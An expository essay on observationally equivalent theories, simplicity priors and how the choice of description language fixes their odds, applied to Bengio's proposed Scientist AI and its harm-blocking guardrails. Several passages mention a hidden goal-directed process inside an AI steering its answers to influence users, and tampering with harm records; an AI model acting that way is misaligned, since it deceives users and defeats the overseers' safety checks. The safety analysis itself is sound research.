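# Theories that make identical predictions, and how the choice of description language ranks them

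## Rival theories with the same predictions, and the machine that is asked to choose

Two theories are observationally equivalent when they assign the same probability to every possible observation, including every experimental result. They may still disagree about what the world is like. One may include an entity that the other leaves out, or they may give different values to a quantity that no instrument can measure. Philosophers of science have discussed such cases since the nineteenth century, usually calling the problem underdetermination because the evidence does not determine which theory is true.

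Some methods of reasoning rank these theories anyway. Bayesian statistics treats learning as the updating of probabilities, and its users often give simpler theories a higher starting probability, measuring simplicity by the length of a theory's shortest statement. Two observationally equivalent theories usually differ in length, so one ranks higher even though no data favour it, and which one ranks higher can depend on the language used to state them. This matters in practice for the Scientist AI, a proposed AI system in a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that would weigh theories in roughly this way and report the resulting probabilities to its users.

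### Temporary and permanent agreement

The definition refers to probabilities because many theories leave the outcome of an experiment open. "Observation" has to cover whole records as well as single readings. Suppose that on one theory a coin is fair at every toss, while on a rival theory the mint made one random choice about whether the coin would always land heads or always land tails. Both theories give heads a probability of one half on the first toss. But a head followed by a tail has probability one quarter on the fair-coin theory and zero on the rival, so the two are not equivalent. Rivals must also be incompatible. Tulodziecki insists on this in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, since two compatible theories could be variants of each other.

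Much of the agreement between real scientific theories is weaker than this and temporary, because often two theories merely fit the data collected so far. Tulodziecki's example is the rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light, which both explained refraction and several other effects. The white spot experiment distinguished them by showing that a small round disc casts a shadow with a bright point at its centre, as the wave theory predicts. The same situation arises whenever someone draws a curve through points on a graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point eliminates infinitely many of these curves, but infinitely many remain.

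In other cases an experiment could separate the theories but nobody can carry it out. This often happens with causal claims. If A and B are correlated, A may cause B or B may cause A, and both models can fit passively collected data. Bengio notes in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal models can survive even infinite data of this kind. Changing A and watching B would show which model is right, but nobody can do that when A is, say, the mass of a galaxy. This kind of equivalence lasts only as long as the practical obstacle does. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that judgments of equivalence are provisional, partly because new instruments and methods keep changing what people can observe.

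Theories are observationally equivalent in the strict sense only if no possible experiment could distinguish them, whatever its budget or instruments. If they agree only on the experiments that are feasible now, a later experiment could still separate them.

### Absolute velocity

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton held that space exists in its own right, so that a body has an absolute velocity through space as well as velocities relative to other bodies. To Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, van Fraassen adds the claim that the centre of mass of the solar system moves through absolute space at a constant velocity v. Each value of v gives a different theory, T(v), and at most one of these infinitely many theories can be true. In T(0) the solar system is at rest, while in another it moves at 30 kilometres per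 second in a particular direction.

Their equivalence follows from the form of Newton's laws. The laws connect forces with accelerations, and the gravitational force between two bodies depends only on their masses and the distance between them. Suppose we take any history of the universe that obeys the laws and add the same constant velocity u to everything in it, so that a body at position x(t) is at x(t) + ut instead. The distance between any two bodies stays the same, because ut cancels when one position is subtracted from the other. Accelerations also stay the same, because the second derivative of ut is zero. The altered universe therefore obeys the same laws. Every clock, ruler and telescope in it gives the same readings as before, since a reading depends on where a pointer stands relative to a scale. Newton knew this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which presents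 the example in terms of the velocity of the whole universe. He still believed that the universe was at rest.

The theories T(v) are equivalent, however, only if Newtonian mechanics is the whole of physics. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in an ether, a medium that carries light, and hoped to detect the Earth's motion through it by optical experiments. If we add to T(v) the assumption that the ether is at rest in absolute space, different values of v give different predictions. Laudan and Leplin objected more generally that a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, and that those assumptions change. The standard reply is to compare complete systems of the world, including all their auxiliary assumptions. That reply seems right, and it suits the present topic because a machine that models everything it observes has to work with something close to complete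 systems.

John Earman, a philosopher of physics, argued in 1993 that cosmology contains at least two genuine examples of such cases. In one, Einstein's general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even idealised observers who lived forever could not gather the evidence to tell apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, John Manchak later argued that the problem remains even if the laws found locally hold everywhere. André Kukla went further and offered a recipe for constructing a rival to any theory. Under the rival, the world behaves according to the original theory whenever someone observes it and in some other way when nobody does.

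Most philosophers of science do not worry about Kukla's recipe. Kyle Stanford objects that it only revives Descartes' evil deceiver, who casts doubt on every belief equally and so poses no special problem for science. Philip Kitcher advises waiting to consider a rival until somebody produces a serious one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes van Fraassen's different solution, which is that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. Someone who accepts Newtonian mechanics in this sense needs no opinion about v.

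These policies are reasonable for people, but they don't work for a program that must assign a probability to every theory it can express. Such a program gives some weight to Kukla's rivals whether or not anyone has taken them seriously.

### Probability and length

Bayesian reasoning assigns a probability to each theory before the data come in, called the prior. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results for all theories add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each theory once the data are taken into account. For two theories the rescaling drops out:

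posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of likelihoods

Suppose the fair-coin theory and its rival start out equally probable, and the coin lands heads three times in a row. The fair-coin theory gave that result a probability of 1/8 and the rival gave it 1/2, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the rival. A tail on the next toss would then reduce the rival's probability to zero.

This arithmetic does not determine the prior. One well-known proposal, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, bases it on description length, the number of bits in the shortest statement of a theory in a given description language. That language may be a programming language or any other code. Under a simplicity prior, a theory's starting probability halves with each extra bit. Bengio writes it as proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the length "in some language". A theory that needs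 ten more bits than its competitor therefore starts 1,024 times less probable.

Evidence can overcome a handicap of that size. If the always-the-same-side theory takes ten bits more to state than the fair-coin theory, eleven heads in a row make up the difference, because that run is 1,024 times more probable under the first theory. No data can do the same for T(0) or T(v). Both give every observation the same probability, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds.

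### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals that might be harmful. Their system would explain observations and answer questions, without being trained to bring anything about. It has two parts. A world model generates theories, in the form of cause-and-effect relationships, and weights each by its posterior probability given the data. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. In principle, it averages the probabilities that the theories give to Y, using the posterior probabilities as weights. In practice, there are far too many theories to sum over, so a neural network approximates the average, and the approximation should improve with more computing power.

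The averaging is meant to make the system safer. When several explanations fit the data equally well, ordinary training methods often settle on one, and the system may then give wrong answers with high confidence. If one of two equally good explanations implies that an action would cause harm, Bengio and colleagues want the system to report an intermediate probability of harm. One intended use is a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

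The system would also answer questions about things that nobody has observed. The training data may show that someone wrote a certain sentence. Whether the sentence is true is an unobserved cause of the writing, perhaps alongside the writer's intentions, and the inference machine should be able to give a probability for it. Evidence bears on many such questions, since liars leave traces and other sources may contradict the sentence. But the inference machine also accepts questions on which no evidence could bear, such as whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space. These are latent questions in a strict sense, because they concern unobserved parts of the world on which observationally equivalent theories can disagree.

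Bengio and colleagues state that every query has a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)", which the inference machine approximates. Uniqueness matters to them because, if several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal-directed process inside the system could choose among them and so influence the people who rely on its answers. They worry about questions with an impossible premise. A conditional probability is a ratio, and when the premise has probability zero, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Their remedy is to exclude inconsistent questions.

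They also state that of two theories with equal likelihood, the one with the shorter description is exponentially more likely in the posterior. In ordinary science this version of Occam's razor is fairly harmless, since the next experiment may well break the tie. It matters much more for observationally equivalent theories, because their likelihoods will always be equal, so the difference in length permanently determines the odds.

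A theory's length has to be measured in some language. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question but do not answer it. They also say it remains open whether the Bayesian formalism is sufficiently agnostic about the choice of theories, though they adopt the Bayesian posterior for the paper.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), the follow-up, is far more formal but keeps the same kind of prior. The prior must give every causal model a probability above zero, and it should be broad and neutral, for example by being biased towards short descriptions. Theories may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which does not by itself settle how many bits a given theory takes. The paper also mentions two models that nothing could tell apart. In one, an object's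 mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other, its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms. It doesn't matter which of those two gets more weight. Absolute velocity is a less trivial case, because T(0) and T(v) at least appear to describe different worlds.

The uniqueness claim in the 2026 paper is that, given the prior, the data and a query whose premise is possible, exactly one posterior probability exists, and the training objective reaches its minimum only there. This is mathematically correct, for latent questions as well as any others. It also provides much of what the safety argument needs. The designers fix the description language before training begins, so the choice of language gives the finished system no freedom to pick between answers. (Bengio and colleagues place priors deliberately engineered to steer the system towards harm outside the scope of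 their argument.) But the mathematics gives no reason to think this probability is the right one for anybody who might have picked a different language.

Suppose two laboratories build the system with the same data, the same training method and unlimited computing power. For simplicity, suppose also that only T(0) and one rival, T(v), remain in contention. T(0) is ten bits shorter in the first laboratory's description language, and T(v) is ten bits shorter in the second's. The two machines give identical answers about any experiment, because both theories predict the same results, however the weight is divided between them. But the first machine gives a probability of about 99.9% that the solar system is at rest in absolute space, and the second gives about 0.1%. Each figure is the only correct answer according to that machine's world model, and more data will not bring the two closer.

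## Why no observation changes the odds

More data cannot bring the two laboratories closer, and the odds form of Bayes' rule shows why. Write P(T) for the prior of a theory T and P(D | T) for its likelihood on the data D. Then, for any two theories,

P(T1 | D) / P(T2 | D) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(D | T1) / P(D | T2)]

If T1 and T2 are observationally equivalent, the likelihood ratio P(D | T1) / P(D | T2) is 1 for all possible data D, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. This holds whether D is one pointer reading or the complete record of every experiment anyone will ever perform.

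Choosing each experiment in light of earlier results doesn't change the odds. Under each theory, the probability of the whole record is a product, with one factor for each choice and one for each result. The choices depend only on the record so far, so their factors are the same under both theories. The factors for the results are also the same, because the theories make identical predictions. The only exception is a result that both theories rule out, which makes both probabilities zero and leaves the odds undefined.

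The proof is consistent with evidence changing the probability of each equivalent theory. For example, T(0) and T(v) are the Newtonian theories on which the solar system is at rest in absolute space or moving through it, and a rival physics R has no absolute space and makes different predictions. In an experiment with two possible results, both Newtonian theories give result A a probability of 0.8 and result B a probability of 0.2, while R gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

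| | Before | After result A | After result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(0) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| T(v) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| T(0) and T(v) together | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The Newtonian pair gains or loses a lot of probability, depending on the result. But T(0) is four times as probable as T(v) in every column, because the evidence multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

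### Identified and unidentified parts

Statisticians face this problem in models with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. This sorts the possible values into classes, and data can distinguish two values only if they belong to different classes.

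It often helps to rewrite such a model so that the two kinds of information are separate. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, uses φ for the identified part, which fixes the probabilities of all the data, and λ for the unidentified part, which makes no further difference to them. In van Fraassen's example, φ would cover the masses and relative motions of the bodies, and λ would be the absolute velocity v. Bayes' rule becomes

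p(φ, λ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) × p(φ) × p(λ | φ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The data appear only in the first factor, which does not contain λ. Updating therefore replaces p(φ) with p(φ | D) and leaves p(λ | φ), the distribution of λ for each given value of φ, exactly as it was. The result for two theories is the special case in which λ has only two possible values.

Bayesians have disagreed for decades about how much this should trouble them. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) reviews the debate, starting with Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Lindley had a point, since any prior whose probabilities add up to one yields a well-defined posterior. Joseph Kadane replied a few years later that identification is a property of the likelihood function, and so is the same for Bayesians as for everybody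 else. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because in such a model some quantities always have the same distribution before and after the data, so part of the answer is simply the prior.

Gustafson illustrates this with an HIV survey of 787 people. The tests were negative for 699 of them and positive for 52, and the other 36 results were missing. The identified part consists of the population shares of negative, positive and missing results. The unidentified part is the fraction of the missing results that would have been positive. If we start by treating every value of that fraction as equally probable, we end in the same position whatever the survey finds. Within the sample, then, the share of people with HIV could be anything from 6.6% to 11.2%. A survey of a million people with the same rate of missing results would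 locate the ends of that range more precisely for the population, but the range would stay about as wide. (Here the obstacle is practical, since someone could find the 36 people and test them again.)

In most statistical problems, a large enough sample makes the prior irrelevant. That fails here because, as Liao and Simoni (2013) explain in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, the data settle only the range of possible values. The prior determines which values inside that range are more probable, even with unlimited data. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that in large samples the prior makes Bayesian intervals shorter than classical confidence intervals. A classical interval has to allow for the true value lying anywhere in the range, whereas a 90% Bayesian interval can leave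 out a tenth of the probability.

### Learning about a quantity that nobody can measure

A small example shows both the rule and an apparent exception to it. Suppose that a and b are two numbers and that no instrument responds to anything except their sum. A statistician gives them independent standard normal priors, which are bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. An exact measurement then shows that a + b = 2. For independent normal priors with variances V(a) and V(b), the posterior for a is another bell curve, with

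mean = 2 × V(a) / [V(a) + V(b)]

variance = V(a) × V(b) / [V(a) + V(b)]

With both prior variances equal to 1, a ends up with mean 1 and variance 0.5. Suppose a colleague agrees about everything except the prior variance of a, which the colleague sets at 4. The colleague's result for a is mean 1.6 and variance 0.8, because the measurement shifts the estimate of the more uncertain quantity further. The statistician gives a 50% probability that a is greater than 1, and the colleague gives about 75%. They both know the sum exactly, so no further data can reconcile them. The measurement created some of the disagreement, since both began with a best estimate of zero for a.

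Instrument noise only delays this. Florens and Simoni discuss a version in which each reading of the sum has an error with variance 1. If the readings average 2, the two estimates of a are about 0.67 and 1.33 after one reading, and 0.995 and 1.597 after a hundred. The two estimates converge to different numbers.

The statistician's estimate of a moved from 0 to 1 even though a is unidentified. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the distribution of a *given the sum*. That distribution never changed. Before the measurement, the statistician already held that if the sum was 2, then a had mean 1 and variance 0.5. The measurement showed only that the sum was 2. Gustafson calls this indirect learning. It works through the prior correlation between a and the sum, which is about 0.71 for the statistician and 0.89 for the colleague.

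The choice of prior also affects which beliefs the data will leave unchanged. For the statistician, the difference a − b is uncorrelated with the sum, so its mean stays at 0 and its variance at 2 after the measurement. It is one of the quantities Poirier had in mind. For the colleague, the mean of a − b moves from 0 to 1.2, and the quantity that doesn't change is a − 4b.

This makes unidentified quantities easy to miss in practice. The preprint *On Identification of Bayesian DSGE Models*, which covers a family of models that macroeconomists use for the whole economy, shows that the prior and posterior of an unidentified parameter can differ even when the priors on the parameters are independent, as they are for a and b. A researcher who sees such a difference may wrongly conclude that the data were informative about that parameter. A more telling check is to change the prior and see whether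 the posterior still changes when there are plenty of data.

Indirect learning can happen with whole theories too. Suppose two systems of physics are in contention. Each has a version where the solar system is at rest and a version where it is moving, and no observation can distinguish the two versions. The prior favours rest by 4 to 1 within the first system and is evenly split within the second. If the two systems start out equally probable, the overall probability of rest is 65%. Evidence that raises the probability of the first system to 80% also raises the probability of rest, to 74%. The probability of rest rises because the evidence supports the system in which the prior favours rest, not because anyone has detected absolute velocity.

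Gustafson found a similar effect in the HIV survey. Analysts often assume that results are "missing at random", which here means that people with and without HIV were equally likely to have a missing result. Nobody can test this from the survey data alone. Yet when Gustafson compared a model that includes the assumption with one that doesn't, the data favoured the assumption by a factor of 3.73, which raised its probability from 50% to 79%. This happened because the two models had different priors for the rate of missing results. All rates were equally probable under the model with the assumption, while very low rates were improbable under the model without it. Only 36 of the 787 results were missing, which fitted the first prior better. The assumption became more probable because of how many results were missing, and the data had no bearing on why they were missing.

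*Uncertain Identification* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella, 2020) shows that data change the relative probability of two models only if the models can differ in the patterns of data they allow, or if they have different priors over those patterns. In the paper's example, which concerns employment and wages, one model assumes that wages do not affect employers' demand for labour. The other assumes only that higher wages do not increase demand or reduce the supply of workers. Both models can reproduce any combination of variances and correlation in the data, so if they have the same prior over those combinations, their odds never change.

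If the models have different priors, the data do change the odds, but by a limited amount. As the sample grows, the factor by which the odds change approaches the ratio of the two prior densities at the true value of φ. Such models are not strictly observationally equivalent, because a model with adjustable parameters assigns the data a probability averaged over its prior, and different priors over the patterns give different averages.

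### Which answers depend on the split

Suppose that two equivalent theories have posterior probabilities w1 and w2 and that both give the next observation a probability p. Their contribution to the weighted average that a Bayesian system reports is

w1 × p + w2 × p = (w1 + w2) × p

which depends only on their combined weight. Equivalent theories must agree on p, even after any amount of data. The probability of the next observation given the record so far is the probability of the longer record divided by the probability of the shorter one, and the theories agree on both.

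After result A in the table, the Newtonian pair, T(0) and T(v), has a combined weight of 0.8. If the pair gives some further result a probability of 0.9 and R gives it 0.3, the system gives it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Swapping the weights of T(0) and T(v) leaves the probability of this observable result at 0.78, but lowers the probability of a latent claim, that the solar system is at rest in absolute space, from 0.64 to 0.16.

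Observations are guaranteed to leave the odds unchanged only within a group of equivalent theories. Changing the description language usually also changes the weight of the whole group, which affects predictions while data are scarce. Evidence can correct an error in that weight because other groups make different predictions.

Some questions about unobserved things don't depend on the split. Florens and Simoni count a function of the parameters as identified if it has the same value for all equivalent parameter values, and the same test works for questions. An example in Lim's *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) can illustrate this. Researchers study a policy in one population to decide whether to adopt it in another, and they know that the two effects differ by at most 1. If the study establishes an effect of 2, the effect in the other population lies between 1 and 3, so every prior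 that respects those limits implies that the policy will have a positive effect there. Whether the effect will be greater than 2 depends on the prior, at least until someone studies that population. One response is to report the range of answers that several priors give.

### A safety guarantee and its assumptions

Convergence theorems give conditions under which a Bayesian learner will find the truth in the end. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves one for a guardrail that would block an AI's dangerous actions. The posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 if the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory has a prior above zero, and all the theories are distinct as probability distributions over the data. The last condition excludes observationally equivalent theories, so the theorem does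 not rule out permanent disagreement between them.

Without that assumption, the theorem could still hold in a weaker form, with the posterior converging on the group of theories equivalent to the true one. That is enough for predictions but may not be enough for safety. Bengio and colleagues allow harm to be something the data do not record, so equivalent theories can give it different probabilities. Their guardrail for this setting finds the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, then uses that theory's probability of harm as an upper limit. Suppose the true theory gives an action a 30% chance of causing harm, while an equivalent theory gives it a 10% chance and has 99 times the prior weight. Once the data have eliminated all other theories, the products are 0.003 for the true theory and 0.099 for the equivalent one. The guardrail therefore reports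 a limit of 10%, however much more data it receives.

For data that are not independent draws, Bengio and colleagues drop the requirement that theories be distinct and prove a weaker result. The true theory may never become the most probable, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior, where δ is a small number that the designer chooses. A guardrail can therefore keep a set of plausible theories and act on the highest estimate of harm among them. A theory stays in the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories. This works for the example above if α is small enough to keep the true theory in the set.

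The paper applies this to a worrying pair of theories about an AI's training data. A label could mark the cases where harm occurred, or the cases where somebody *recorded* harm. While the recording works properly, the two theories make the same predictions and their odds stay at the prior odds. A faulty record would separate them, so they are not strictly equivalent, but it would count in favour of the theory about records, which is the wrong one for safety. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories in the set from the beginning. If the theory about actual harm treats tampering with the records as harmful, the system can then try to avoid the first case of tampering.

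They also tested their guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options, each with some combination of ten features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. A reward above a certain threshold counted as harm and ended the game. Two possible lists could be equivalent theories, implying the same rewards, for instance if they differed only on a feature that none of the options had. This equivalence caused no problems because harm depended only on the reward. The choice of α mattered much more. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often came to harm, while with α close to 0, it blocked almost everything.

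The guarantee holds only if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. In the game, all 1,024 possible lists had the same prior, so the true list's prior was known to be 1/1,024. Under a simplicity prior, the true theory's prior depends on how many bits the theory takes in the chosen description language. If it takes ten more bits in one language than in another, α has to be 1,024 times smaller in the first language to give the same guarantee, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

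## How the description language sets the odds

A simplicity prior, which halves a theory's weight for each extra bit in its description, yields probabilities only if the code keeps the total weight finite. If every string of zeros and ones described a theory, there would be 2^n strings of n bits, each with a weight of 2^−n, so the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1. Because there are infinitely many lengths, all the strings together would have infinite weight, and no rescaling could make the weights add up to 1.

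The usual remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. Each weight is also the probability that fair coin tosses would spell out that codeword. In 1974 and 1975, Levin, Gács and Chaitin introduced the version of description length that uses such codes, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010).

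Kraft's inequality generalises the example. In any prefix-free code, the weights 2^−L of all the codewords add up to at most 1. The proof in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) treats each codeword as the beginning of a binary fraction. The codeword 10, for instance, stands for the numbers whose binary expansion begins 0.10, which fill the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword of L bits takes up an interval of length 2^−L, and two intervals overlap only if one codeword begins with the other. In a prefix-free code this never happens, so the intervals fit between 0 and 1 without overlapping, and their lengths add up to at most 1.

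The converse is also true, and it matters more here. For any list of lengths whose weights add up to at most 1, some prefix-free code has exactly those lengths. One can build it by laying the intervals end to end from 0 upwards, longest first, and reading each codeword off the point where its interval begins. Dropping the prefix-free requirement allows no new sets of lengths, because by McMillan's theorem, given in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the lengths in any code that can be decoded without ambiguity obey the same inequality. The inequality does not depend on what the codewords mean, so whoever designs the code can choose which theory gets a short codeword and which a long one.

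If the weights add up to less than 1, rescaling fixes that and cancels out of any comparison. For two theories A and B with description lengths L(A) and L(B),

prior odds of A to B = 2^−L(A) / 2^−L(B) = 2^[L(B) − L(A)]

### How far two languages can disagree

A short list of codewords can describe only the theories on the list. Simplicity priors meant to cover every computable theory therefore use a universal language, meaning a programming language that can run programs written in any other. A description of a theory is then a program that prints the theory's full statement.

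The choice among universal languages has a limited effect on description length. Let U and V be two such languages. Let t1 be the length of a program in U that translates descriptions from V, and t2 the length of a program in V that translates descriptions from U. These are the translation constants. The invariance theorem holds that, for every theory T,

L_U(T) ≤ L_V(T) + t1

L_V(T) ≤ L_U(T) + t2

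Muhlstein (2020) gives a version of the proof in *The Relativity of Induction*. Putting the translation program in front of the shortest description of T in V gives a description of T in U with length L_V(T) + t1. The shortest description in U can't be longer than that. Exchanging the two languages gives the second line. (The code has to be prefix-free here too, since otherwise the computer could not detect where the translation program ends and the description begins.) The constants depend on the two languages but not on T, so the same limit applies to theories of any length.

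For a pair of theories, the base-2 logarithm of the odds of A to B is L(B) − L(A). Moving from V to U changes it by

[L_U(B) − L_V(B)] − [L_U(A) − L_V(A)]

The invariance theorem implies that each bracket lies between −t2 and t1. The whole expression therefore lies between −(t1 + t2) and t1 + t2, so the log-odds in the two languages can differ by at most the sum of the two translation constants.

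This limit only weakly constrains the odds between two theories, because the odds depend on the difference between two description lengths, which may be only a few bits. A translation constant of 1,000 bits hardly affects the measured length of a data file that takes a million bits to describe. But two such constants, each the size of 125 characters of plain text, allow the log-odds to differ between languages by 2,000 bits, a factor of about 10^602. The theorem doesn't imply that two real languages would disagree this much, but it doesn't rule it out.

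### Reversing the odds

Even a few bits are enough to change which theory is ahead. Suppose that A and B are observationally equivalent and have these lengths in two description languages:

| | Length of A | Length of B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 bits | 104 bits | 16 to 1 for A |
| Second language | 104 bits | 100 bits | 16 to 1 for B |

If these are the only two theories considered, A has a probability of about 94% in the first language and about 6% in the second.

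A second language like this is easy to make from the first. It decodes the same codewords in the same way, but if the result is the statement of A, the computer prints the statement of B instead, and vice versa. This swaps the lengths of A and B and affects no other theory. A program that translates between the two languages needs only the two statements, which take 204 bits, and a short instruction. The log-odds change by 8 bits, well within the limit of roughly 400.

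The swap also leaves the combined weight of A and B unchanged. Predictions depend only on that combined weight, so a system using one language would make the same predictions about every observation as a system using the other, even before either had seen any data.

Another method is to reserve a codeword for B. Putting a 1 in front of every codeword in the first language frees the strings that begin with 0, and one of those can be assigned to B. If the reserved codeword is the single bit 0, B takes 1 bit and A takes 101 bits, so the odds are 2^100 to 1 for B. A reserved codeword of 97 bits gives exactly 16 to 1. The new language can express everything the old one could with one extra bit, so the constant for translating from the old language to the new one is only 1. In the other direction, the translation program has to contain a description of B.

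Reversals can also happen without such tricks, as with the Newtonian theories T(0) and T(v). One simple code might record the absolute velocity of the solar system. T(0) then needs only a zero, while T(v) needs the digits of v, which might take 30 bits. Another code might record the absolute velocity of a distant star that would be at rest under T(v), so that T(v) needs only the zero and T(0) needs the digits. The first code favours T(0) by about a billion to one and the second favours T(v) by as much, though both are reasonable ways to write down a velocity.

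Muhlstein proves in Theorem 2 that the relative probabilities of any finite set of hypotheses under a Solomonoff prior depend entirely on the choice of description language. His proof is that any mapping from strings to hypotheses counts as a language if a computer can carry it out, and it is easy to specify a mapping that pairs any finite set of strings with any finite set of hypotheses. Theorem 3 extends this result to any finite set of hypotheses consistent with any finite data. Some language gives those hypotheses whatever relative lengths one likes.

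Muhlstein describes some of his results as rather informal, and two details need repair. First, his definition allows every finite string to be a codeword, which leads to the infinite total weight described above, but his argument works equally well with prefix-free codes. Second, his hypotheses are infinite sequences of observations, so T(0) and T(v) would count as a single hypothesis. The theorems apply to equivalent theories only if codewords stand for the statements of theories, as in the examples here.

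In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) list all the theories that a computer can approximate and give each one a positive weight, with the weights totalling at most 1. They prove that if a program can approximate the weights from below, some universal machine has exactly those weights as its prior. Their construction splits each weight into powers of one half and gives the theory a codeword for each piece. A theory with a weight of 3/8, for example, gets one codeword of two bits and one of three, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. (This assumes that a theory's weight is the sum over all its codewords, as in the standard form of Solomonoff's prior, not just the weight of the shortest.) The odds between two listed theories can therefore be 3 to 1, or almost any other ratio a computer can calculate.

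Averaging over many languages to avoid favoring one still amounts to choosing a language. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted average of the priors of all universal machines is itself the prior of some universal machine. The odds then depend on the weights in the average.

### When data make up the difference

The standard defence of simplicity priors is that the choice of description language matters only at first, because accumulating data eventually outweigh it. This is usually right for theories that make different predictions. Suppose a true theory takes 8 bits more to describe than its rival, so that it starts out 256 times less probable. If each observation favours the true theory by 0.01 bits on average, measured by the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, about 800 observations make up the difference.

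A slightly biased coin provides evidence at about this rate. If the coin lands heads 56% of the time and the rival theory is that it is fair, each head favours the true theory by 0.16 bits and each tail counts against it by 0.18 bits. Heads are more common, so the average toss favours the true theory by about 0.01 bits. After 800 tosses the total averages about 8 bits, but luck typically shifts it by about 5 bits either way. After 8,000 tosses the average is over 80 bits, with a typical variation of about 15, and the 8-bit handicap hardly matters.

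The next table compares two languages. The true theory is 8 bits longer than its rival in the first and 8 bits shorter in the second. The figures assume that the evidence arrives at exactly its average rate.

| Observations | Evidence for the true theory | Its probability in the first language | Its probability in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 8 bits | 50% | 99.998% |
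| 1,600 | 16 bits | 99.6% | over 99.999% |

The log-odds in the two languages differ by 16 bits in every row, because the evidence adds the same number of bits to both. But the probabilities converge as both log-odds grow, since a theory 8 bits ahead is nearly as probable as one 24 bits ahead. If the rival theory makes identical predictions, each observation adds zero bits, so the log-odds stay at −8 and +8, and the probabilities at 0.4% and 99.6%, however many observations there are.

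### The general convergence theorem

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, examines this defence using the example of predicting what follows a row of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But this depends on which operations the language treats as basic. On some universal machines, which Neth calls "gruesome", the switching sequence has the shorter program. The name comes from Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. After ten zeros, a system based on a gruesome machine may predict a one.

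The reply is that all Solomonoff priors converge, which Neth derives from the invariance theorem. A program for one machine also runs on another once it has a translator in front of it, so the second machine's prior gives any string of data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the first machine's prior gives it. Any event with zero probability under one prior therefore has zero probability under the other. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two such priors almost surely converge as they are updated on the same data, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event shrinks to zero. There may be exceptions, but their total probability is zero.

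The harm from a poor choice of language is also limited. Young measures errors by logarithmic loss, the number of bits by which an outcome was unexpected. A Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds that of any other machine's predictions by less than the length of the program that simulates the other machine. If that program takes 1,000 bits, the excess stays below 1,000 bits even over an endless sequence. But the program can be arbitrarily long, so a sufficiently bad language can make this guarantee arbitrarily weak. Neth adds that long-run convergence does not justify any particular prediction after a finite number of observations.

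None of this affects equivalent theories, because the "events" in the convergence theorem are sets of possible data sequences. "The next ten digits are all zero" and "a one will appear eventually" are events, but "the solar system is at rest in absolute space" is not, because T(0) and T(v) are compatible with exactly the same sequences. Two systems can therefore satisfy the theorem and still disagree about absolute rest forever, as the machines from the two laboratories would.

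### Approximations that may never converge

Neth mainly argues that the defence has a gap even where theories make different predictions. No Solomonoff prior is computable, because no program can find the shortest description of every string, so a real system has to use an approximation, such as one that stops searching for shorter programs after a fixed time. Approximations based on different languages may not converge.

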